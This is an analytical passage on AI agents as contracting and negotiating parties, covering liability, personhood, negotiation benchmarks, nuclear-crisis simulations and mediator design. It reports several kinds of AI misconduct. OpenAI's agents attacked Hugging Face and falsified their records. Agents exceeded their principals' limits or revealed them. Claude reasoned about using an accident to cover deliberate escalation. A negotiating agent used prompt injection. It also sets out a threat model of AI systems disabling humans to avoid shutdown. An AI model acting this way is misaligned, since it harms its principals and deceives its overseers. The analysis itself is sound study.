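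Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent misreads a catalog and offers 250 times the usual price for surgical gloves. The supplier's sales agent notes in its reasoning that the buyer has made a mistake, and accepts at once. The people at the supplier and the developer knew nothing about the gloves, so if a court considers only what they knew, the hospital has to pay. The court could avoid this by treating the agent's reasoning as the supplier's knowledge, but the Quoine judgment offers no basis for that. Mance's test gives the fair result more directly, since any reasonable supplier would have seen the error. The test would be less helpful if the two agents had settled a lawsuit, because lawsuits have no market price.

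The majority's rule also gives the supplier a reason not to read its agent's records, since seeing the error and doing nothing could count against it. Singapore law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to a fact as knowledge of it. But a supplier whose agent holds a million conversations a day can honestly say it didn't read the one in dispute.

Lawyers disagree about whether AI agents need new contract law. Zhai argues in *Autonomous systems* that existing law can deal with the agents' legal status, the contracts they form and their unexpected outputs. In *Artificial acceptance*, the English law firm Cripps regards an AI system as an instrument, so whoever uses it must accept the terms it agrees to. Gilbert + Tobin, in *Agentic commerce*, is less sure that a court can find a person's intention in terms that an autonomous system chose using its own "judgement", especially if the person's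 instructions were vague.

Legislation mostly favors holding the user to the deal. Under the Ohio statute reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* for countries to enact. The model law lets the parties agree on who answers for an automated system's actions, and otherwise holds the person who uses the system responsible. Users can't escape responsibility merely because the outcome surprised them, although a separate article covers unexpected actions. Even so, the November paper *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the law on contracts formed between two agents as unsettled.

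Businesses can settle some of this in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The parties can list which systems may act for them, define an "unexpected outcome", and choose what happens when one occurs. In one version, the user is not bound if it gives prompt notice. In another, the user must notify the other party so that the two can review what happened, and the user is released only if both agree. A mediator could easily help with such a review. If Quoine's customers had traded under the first version, a message the next morning would probably have been prompt enough, and the argument would have been about whether a price of 10 bitcoins was unexpected.

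### What a mediator should ask about an agent

An agent in a mediation may accept terms that its principal, the person or organization it acts for, never approved. In the Quoine case, Mance similarly wondered whether Quoine had any authority to bind Pulsar by selling bitcoins that Pulsar did not own, but nobody had argued the point. The principal can avoid such doubts by putting the agent's powers in writing, for example by allowing it to pay up to 6 million and requiring a named manager's approval for anything else. If the other side sees that limit, it will ask for 6 million, so the mediator could keep the limit secret and confirm only at the end that the agreed sum falls within it.

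*Law at the Speed of AI* gives an example of a stricter control. An agent must check in five times a day for instructions on how many movie tickets to buy, and it buys none if nobody answers. The same kind of clause would suit a settlement, so that no deal is made unless a person answers.

A company can also run many copies of an agent, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Two copies with the same instructions may respond differently, so one could accept an offer that another has just refused. A list of approved systems doesn't solve this, because all the copies have the same name. The parties could agree that only a message signed with a particular digital key is binding, and the company could give that key to one copy or to a manager. The mediator should also find out whether the copies can communicate, because if they can, a secret shared with one may reach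 all of them.

If the company retrains or replaces the model, it is still bound by the deal, because the contract is the company's. B2C2 could not have got out of its trades by rewriting its program. Promises about an agent's future behavior are harder to keep, since a new model may behave differently in the situation that caused the dispute. The problem would come up often, because developers now replace their best models every few months. The company should therefore promise a result, such as staying out of hospital servers, whichever model it uses, and repeat the agreed tests after every change.

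The European draft also helps here, because a new model that is not on the agreed list counts as an ineligible system. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner let the parties decide in advance on the consequences of using one. In the strictest version, the company is responsible for everything the model does, covers the other side's losses and cannot plead that the outcome was unexpected.

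An AI agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence. Boonen could explain to a judge why he had chosen 10 bitcoins. An AI agent can also give an explanation, but a court can't punish it for lying, and it may be wrong even if it doesn't mean to deceive, because it produces the explanation afterwards from whatever records it has. Those records may be unreliable too, as they were when OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs. UNCITRAL also notes that it may be difficult to trace an autonomous system's output to the will of a particular party. The mediator should use the agent's account only to decide what to look for in logs that the agent could not change.

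An agent's behavior is in one respect easier to investigate than a person's, because experts can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it does the same thing. They can't do this if the company has deleted the model or closed off access, as OpenAI did with its prototype. A mediator should therefore ask the company on the first day to preserve the model.

An agent also owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages, but its principal can if it has one. The injured party may want the agent shut down, retrained or cut off from the internet. Only the people who control the computers it runs on can promise that, and the settlement should let somebody check that they have done it.

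### An agent that acts for nobody

Suppose a small trading company gives an agent access to a cryptocurrency account and leaves it running on computers paid for in advance. The company then goes out of business, and nobody takes over its property. The agent keeps trading and cheats a supplier. Under the rule UNCITRAL quotes, the agent's acts are attributed to whoever uses it, but nobody uses it any longer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, described gaps like this in a discussion paper in July 2025. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's warning that sometimes "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does.

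An agent that disobeys its principal is different from one that acts for nobody. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could still talk to OpenAI. Before deciding that an agent acts for nobody, a mediator should look for its developer, the owner of its accounts and the company that rents out the computers it runs on.

If there really is nobody behind the agent, mediation in the ordinary sense is impossible, because no one can legally consent to it or be held to the result. The supplier could still bargain with the agent, which controls money even if the law does not recognize it as the owner. As in a negotiation with a kidnapper, no court would enforce the deal, and each side would keep it only as long as it benefited. The company that hosts the agent's computers would have much more leverage than a mediator, since it can switch them off.

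### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, would change the law so that people and AI systems can make binding deals. *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers future AI systems with goals of their own and enough power to fight for them. Humans could try to shut such systems down, and the systems could try to disable humans first. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Many small trades would then give both sides a reason to keep the peace, as trade can between countries.

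Suppose, as a simplified example, that a successful attack would be worth 20 to an AI system, once, and that trading with humans would be worth 3 a year. If the system expects trade to continue for at least seven years, it gains more from peace. This result depends heavily on the numbers. If the system could soon make everything it buys from humans, or could attack and still keep most of the benefits of trade, contract rights would not restrain it. It would also have to trust human courts to rule against humans, and legislators not to repeal its rights. Still, trade is probably more convincing than a bare promise not to switch the system off, because humans would lose something each year if they broke the arrangement.

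People could also make promises to an AI system through a third party, without giving the system any rights. A developer could pay a foundation, which would spend the money on a purpose chosen by the AI system if the system kept its side of the bargain. For example, the developer might reward an agent for reporting that other agents were planning a break-in. Even a few such reports would be valuable, since the outside assessors found none before the attack on Hugging Face. The foundation and the developer are both legal persons, so either could sue the other for breaking the agreement.

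The details of such a fund would matter, as B2C2 found when it lost its trust claim. If the foundation mixed the money with its own and just recorded a balance, the foundation's creditors could probably take the money in a bankruptcy. The fund would need a separate account, a document that clearly creates a trust or something similar, and an independent person with the right to enforce it, since the AI system could not go to court. The system would also have to believe the offer. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that the foundation doesn't exist.

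### A faceless entity

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican that machines are "tools, not persons". He warned that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave the injured "to confront a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, reads this as a point about liability. If a chatbot harmed a child, the company could name its model as responsible, and the family would have nobody to hold to account.

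A developer could let an agent sign contracts in its own name and put only 1,000 dollars in the agent's account. If the agent then caused 10 million dollars of damage, its victims would have only that 1,000 dollars to share.

One reply is that the law already treats some nonhuman entities as persons. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that companies and states can make contracts and own property. Companies feel no joy or pain either, so the pope's remarks about what machines cannot feel don't settle the question, especially since Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety, not AI welfare. But the comparison also supports the pope's practical worry, since people already use companies without assets to avoid paying debts. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring every AI system with contract rights to carry insurance. They could also keep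 its developer liable while granting those rights.

Another reply is that responsibility can disappear even when an AI system is not a legal person, as with the abandoned trading agent. If that agent were a legal person, the supplier could at least sue it for the money it controls. The Law Commission raised legal personality as a "radical" option, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, but also asked how a court should judge the care such a system takes. Comparison with a reasonable professional may not work for a system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Hill Dickinson's *Regulating artificial intelligence* notes that the commission proposed no reforms.

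The pope's objection is strong for agents that have a company behind them. If OpenAI's agents had been legal persons, Hugging Face and Australia might have faced a defendant with no money and no office. The case for personhood is stronger for abandoned agents, but a less drastic rule would deal with most of them. Governments could require a named person or company to take responsibility for every agent that can spend money, and require hosts to switch off any agent that no longer has one. That would also fit the pope's call for clear accountability and remedies for harm.

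## Experiments with AI agents as bargaining parties

Some companies already let AI agents bargain for them. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains. A company that trusts an agent to negotiate with its suppliers may eventually trust one to settle a claim over a break-in. Researchers have tested agents as buyers and sellers, as leaders of nuclear powers, and as players who can hand their decisions to a mediator. None of these experiments involved a real dispute between AI companies or governments, so they are better evidence of how agents can fail than of how often they would.

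### Deals that cost the principal

Getting AI agents to agree is fairly easy. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 recent models in simulated negotiations, and some had agreement rates of at least 97 percent. Even those models got very different results for their principals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9 percent, but scored only 0.52 on the benchmark's measure of how much of the available gain an agent secures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69. A mediator who counts settlements would therefore rate Doubao's agent highly even though its principal might be unhappy with the terms.

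Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude traded the real belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then brought in the goods.

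Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Yet the participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in another, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

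The participants were colleagues trading small things, with little reason to cheat each other. Still, it is worrying that they didn't notice the difference. Approving a settlement that agents have negotiated protects a principal only if the principal can recognize a bad one. A hospital with a cheap agent might sign a poor deal with an AI developer and think it fair.

Older models show the same gap. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, buy and sell cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, the average price was 14 percent lower than when DeepSeek-R1 sold to a copy of itself. Weak buyers lost less, overpaying by 1 to 2 percent. This comparison uses only 39 negotiations, the ones that every pairing completed.

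Zhu and colleagues also counted how often agents broke their instructions. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in 11.8 percent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. Better bargainers didn't always follow instructions more closely. The model o3 was the best bargainer of the nine but exceeded its budget in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller what they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Others kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

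Most of those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still often fail to represent their principals faithfully. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 newer models that bargained on behalf of a person with a private limit. The best, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, represented its principal faithfully in 75 percent of episodes and the four weakest in 6 to 8 percent, while a simple rule-based program did so in 92 percent. Some of the models were tiny, so we can infer little about frontier models from the lowest scores. But across all 17 models, about 48 percent of agreements failed the faithfulness test, so reaching an agreement was poor evidence that an agent had represented its principal faithfully.

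The models in that test broke the principal's limit in 1 to 26 percent of episodes and revealed it to the other side in 2 to 80 percent. Revealing the limit can do as much harm as breaking it, because the other side can then hold out for the full amount.

A mediator might do more for AI agents than for experienced human negotiators. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side something it valued without asking for something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

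This suggests that a mediator should propose a specific trade, such as a smaller payment in return for a promise of early warning, instead of hoping that the agents will find one. The mediator should probably also present a draft before either agent names a figure, because the first figure may determine the outcome.

### Warmth, dominance and impasse

The largest experiment so far compared instructions rather than models. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The 451 resulting agents held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasized warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests).

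Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points than cold agents in the deals they made. Dominant agents claimed more value in their deals, but their conversations ran longer and ended in impasse more often. Warm agents asked more questions and thanked the other side more often, and both habits were associated with success. These are correlations across prompts that people wrote freely, so some other quality of the friendly prompts may have helped.

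In Project Deal, by contrast, employees who told Claude to bargain hard did no better or worse than the rest, after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The market was much smaller, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Participants in the competition also wrote and refined whole strategies, which may change an agent's behavior more than a remark in an interview.

If the pattern holds in disputes, a mediator should worry mainly about deadlock between two dominant agents, and about a lopsided settlement when a warm agent faces a dominant one. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers: warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful. A party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves. A small country negotiating with a large AI developer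 could be in that position.

The agents in the competition did not know each other and had no memory of earlier rounds. Companies that build and host AI systems deal with each other repeatedly, so an agent's rudeness or tricks could harm the company it represents more than the scores reflect.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear strike.

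The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

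The last row makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Payne's game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. GPT-5.2 had itself chosen very high levels of escalation, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model used them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Threats rarely produced restraint. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

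GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other two models, and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. In games with a time limit, the median rose to 900 and it won 75 percent of them. Human mediators often set deadlines to force a decision, but with an agent like this one, a deadline could provoke an attack by the side that expects to lose.

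In the simulated accidents, only the model whose move had gone wrong knew that it was an accident, and some models considered exploiting the other side's confusion. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accidental escalation could cover for a deliberate one. This is a reason to keep people at both ends of any hotline for AI incidents.

### What can a game prove?

Payne's setup may explain much of this aggression. Every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, so a model that conceded could only delay its defeat. In a real crisis, both governments may prefer a compromise to war, and a third party can propose one. The game had no third party, so it is unclear whether the models would have accepted terms from an outsider that they would never have offered themselves.

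The instructions also pushed the models toward certain roles. They described one leader as unpredictable, which partly explains why Gemini, playing that leader, talked about its own unpredictable reputation. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

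With only 21 games, a few unusual runs could change the percentages considerably. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed models' decisions. All of Payne's games were in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, and some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

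Payne did not have people play the same game, so it is hard to say how much of the aggression is peculiar to AI. He does cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave the same US–China crisis to national security experts and to models even older than Payne's, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

These objections are good reasons not to conclude that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war, but they are less reassuring about using one. If a model's choice depends on the wording, the language or the presence of a deadline, a government that has tested it under one set of conditions can't rely on it in a real crisis, where the conditions may differ and nobody can choose the wording in advance.

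### A mediator that acts for both sides

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mediator that can act for the players as well as suggest terms. It follows a rule that everyone knows in advance, and each player chooses whether to let it act for them. It is closer to an escrow agent, who holds both sides' goods until each has delivered, than to a mediator like Cardinal Samoré.

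Suppose that after a break-in, two companies each hold half of the records needed to understand it. Each can cooperate by handing over all its records or defect by withholding them. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6, because it learns the other's secrets and keeps its own, and the other gets 0.

Without a mediator, each company does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. A company that defects gets 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

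We can now add a mediator that cooperates for both companies if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that company. Each company can then cooperate, defect or delegate, and the table shows the payoffs, with the first company's first.

| | Second delegates | Second cooperates on its own | Second defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First delegates** | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
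| **First cooperates on its own** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **First defects on its own** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both companies have delegated to the mediator. If the first company leaves, the mediator will defect for the second. The first company then gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, so leaving cuts its payoff from 4 to at most 1. The same is true for the second company, so neither has a reason to leave.

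The payoff of 6 doesn't affect that comparison, because a company could get it only by defecting against a party that cooperates, and the mediator never cooperates for one company alone. Even if that payoff were 600, the arrangement would still hold as long as mutual cooperation had a higher payoff than mutual defection.

Delegating is also safe for a company even if the other stays out, because the first row of the table is never worse than the third. But if the other stays out and defects, joining gains the company nothing, so two companies that distrust each other could both stay out forever. A third party still has to use its good offices to bring them in.

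*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general definition of a mediator. For every group C of players that might delegate, the mediator has a rule c<sub>C</sub> for how it acts on their behalf. In the example, the mediator cooperates for both companies if both delegate, and defects for a company that delegates alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that in any symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, some rule of this kind makes it stable for everyone to delegate and gives the highest total payoff that such an arrangement can reach.

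One of the three assumptions behind this result is that the mediator controls the action. A company could delegate and then deposit doctored records, which amounts to defecting in secret. Let q be the chance that the mediator catches this in time and withholds the other side's records. A company that cheats gets 1 if caught and 6 if not, an average of 6 − 5q. Cheating has no advantage only if this average is at most 4, so q must be at least 40 percent. The size of the payoff from a successful betrayal therefore matters again. If it were 60, the mediator would have to catch about 95 percent of cheats.

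The mediator must also see who has delegated before it acts. If it had to release the first company's records before knowing whether the second had deposited anything, the second could stay out, defect and collect 6.

Finally, the arrangement requires that nobody act outside it. A company that runs many copies of an agent could have one copy delegate to the mediator while another keeps searching the other side's servers. Outsiders are a bigger problem in larger groups, because punishing them may require the mediator to hurt its own members. In an example from *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), a mediator punishes someone who won't join by sending all its members to the restaurant he has booked. He probably won't eat, but neither will most of the members. If twenty AI developers shared warnings through such a mediator and one refused to join,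 ending the sharing would punish the other nineteen as well.

This mediator is fairly well suited to an exchange of records, because a neutral server can release both sets or neither. It is a poor fit for a promise not to attack, since no state is likely to give a server control of its weapons or hackers.

### Language models try the mediator

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mediator with six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which selfish play hurts everyone. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-company example. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. Without a mechanism to help them, all the newer models defected nearly every time.

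The researchers then let the models design the mediator. Each player proposed a rule, all voted, and they played under the winning rule. In other runs, the researchers tried different ways of supporting cooperation. The table shows average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best.

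| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners who can see a player's record | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o, an older model, lowered the mediator's average by scoring only 0.24 with the mediator. It sometimes identified delegating as the best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Some of the rules the models proposed were faulty, especially in the more complicated games, but one well-designed proposal was often enough because the players could vote for it.

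This is encouraging evidence that selfish agents can recognize the value of a mediator, but it is weaker evidence about disputes, because the players knew every payoff and the mediator had to follow the winning rule exactly. In a dispute over a break-in, the parties disagree about what happened and what it is worth, and the mediator has to interpret messages rather than count delegations. The models also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which probably appeared many times in their training data. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents which cooperate with each other may do so at the expense of people outside the game. For example, two companies' agents could agree to keep an incident from the public.

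AI mediators that use language have so far mostly helped people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator and no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did. It also sent many more messages suggesting trade-offs, and there were signs that it helped people find deals that benefited both sides, though that result was only marginally significant. An experienced mediator would be a harder comparison. Calming the parties may also matter less when they are AI agents, but suggesting trade-offs would help agents that rarely find them on their own.

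*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tests an AI that talks privately with each party before they meet, to learn what they want and prepare them to negotiate. The researchers compared it with a human mediator in a dispute between roommates. They used the AI for preparation partly because it can prepare everyone at once and cheaply, and they left the joint session to a person. That division of labor would probably suit disputes between companies too, at least at first.

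### Too fast for people to review

One person would need about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, to review each negotiation in Vaccaro's competition for five minutes. In Project Deal, nobody reviewed the deals until the agents had finished, which Anthropic said it would not recommend in the real world. If agents settle disputes at the same speed, their principals may learn the terms of an agreement only after it has taken effect.

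The obvious remedy is to let the agents negotiate as fast as they like, but make any deal binding on their principals only after a person with authority to settle has had time to read it. For thousands of small disputes, the parties could let deals below a set limit take effect at once and check a random sample of them afterwards. An agent might then split one large concession into many small ones, so the limit should apply to the total.

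Human approval takes time, which matters most while an attack is still going on. If one company's agent is copying files from another's servers, the victim can't wait until Monday for a manager to approve a truce. The principals could authorize a few reversible steps in advance, such as suspending the agent and preserving its logs, and leave people to settle money and blame later. The truce should last until they do. A truce that expired at a fixed hour would create the kind of deadline that made GPT-5.2 so aggressive in Payne's games.

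### Tricking the mediator

One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition did so by cheating. Its prompt combined a standard bargaining technique with prompt injection, the practice of putting instructions into a message so that the AI reading it obeys them. The agent asked its opponents to reveal the terms they would accept. When they later offered less, it asked how it was supposed to manage on that. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, it ranked in the bottom 12 percent for opponent satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. The risk of leaving an opponent dissatisfied may not do much to deter cheating in a dispute that the parties expect never to repeat.

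The attack targeted other negotiators, and the competition had no mediators. But an AI mediator would be a more attractive target, because both sides tell it things they hide from each other. A party that tricks it could learn the other side's limit, or get it to recommend a lopsided deal.

The parties can reduce the damage from a manipulated AI mediator by not telling it their settlement limits. Each side could instead enter its limit into an ordinary program that only compares the two numbers and can't follow instructions in a message. If a claimant will take 5 million and a developer will pay 7 million, the program reports that a deal is possible and proposes 6 million. The AI mediator reads the arguments and drafts the other terms without seeing either limit. A party could still trick it into drafting something unfair, but the other side can refuse to sign.

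This protection makes the mediator less useful. It can't suggest a trade between cash and a promise of early warning without knowing how much each side values them, whereas the AI in Hale and Gratch's experiment often suggested trades. Both sides also have an incentive to exaggerate. If the claimant enters 6.5 million and the developer 5.5 million, the program reports that no deal is possible, even though their true limits would have allowed one.

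An AI mediator can also fail without being attacked. The paper on the roommate experiment lists sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, among the problems that designers must address. Sycophancy is especially harmful in private meetings. Suppose that two companies, a claimant and a developer, both give the claimant a 60 percent chance of winning 10 million, and would together save 2 million in legal costs by settling. If a flattering mediator persuades the claimant that its chance is 75 percent and the developer that the claimant's chance is only 45 percent, their estimates of the claim's value will differ by 3 million, which is more than they would save, so no settlement would look worthwhile to both. The parties could let an auditor compare what the mediator told each of them, but both would have to trust the auditor with their secrets.

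### The same model on every side

Only a few companies make frontier models, so two parties and their mediator could easily all use the same one. If that model misreads a clause about who pays for a later breach, the claimant's and developer's agents could both accept the clause, and the mediator could confirm that both have understood it correctly. All three approvals may come from the same mistake, so they are weaker evidence than approvals from three independent models would be.

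If three reviewers each miss a flaw 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent and once in ten if they share all their errors. For copies of the same model, the figure would lie somewhere between, because copies don't always give the same answer. CoopEval doesn't help estimate it, because its mediator was a fixed rule and not a language model. Cosentino's result suggests that copies might share the error of giving too much weight to the opening offer. If the parties' agents make this error, a mediator running on the same model may well find the resulting terms reasonable.

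Conflict can also escalate when both sides use the same model. When Claude played against a copy of itself in Payne's simulation, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 against a copy of itself lasted all 40 turns. These are single games, but they show how much the result can depend on which model both sides share. A party that uses the same model as the mediator can also cheat more easily, because it can test tricks on its own copy until one works.

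The parties could require a mediator from a different developer and have a person check the clauses where a mistake would do the most harm. But in a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, both would then have to send confidential records to a competitor such as Google. They could avoid this by having a neutral body run an open model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in. However, the best open models are Chinese, which an American agency might not accept, and a weaker mediator may be easier for the parties' stronger agents to fool. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same text, so using a different developer's model would reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.
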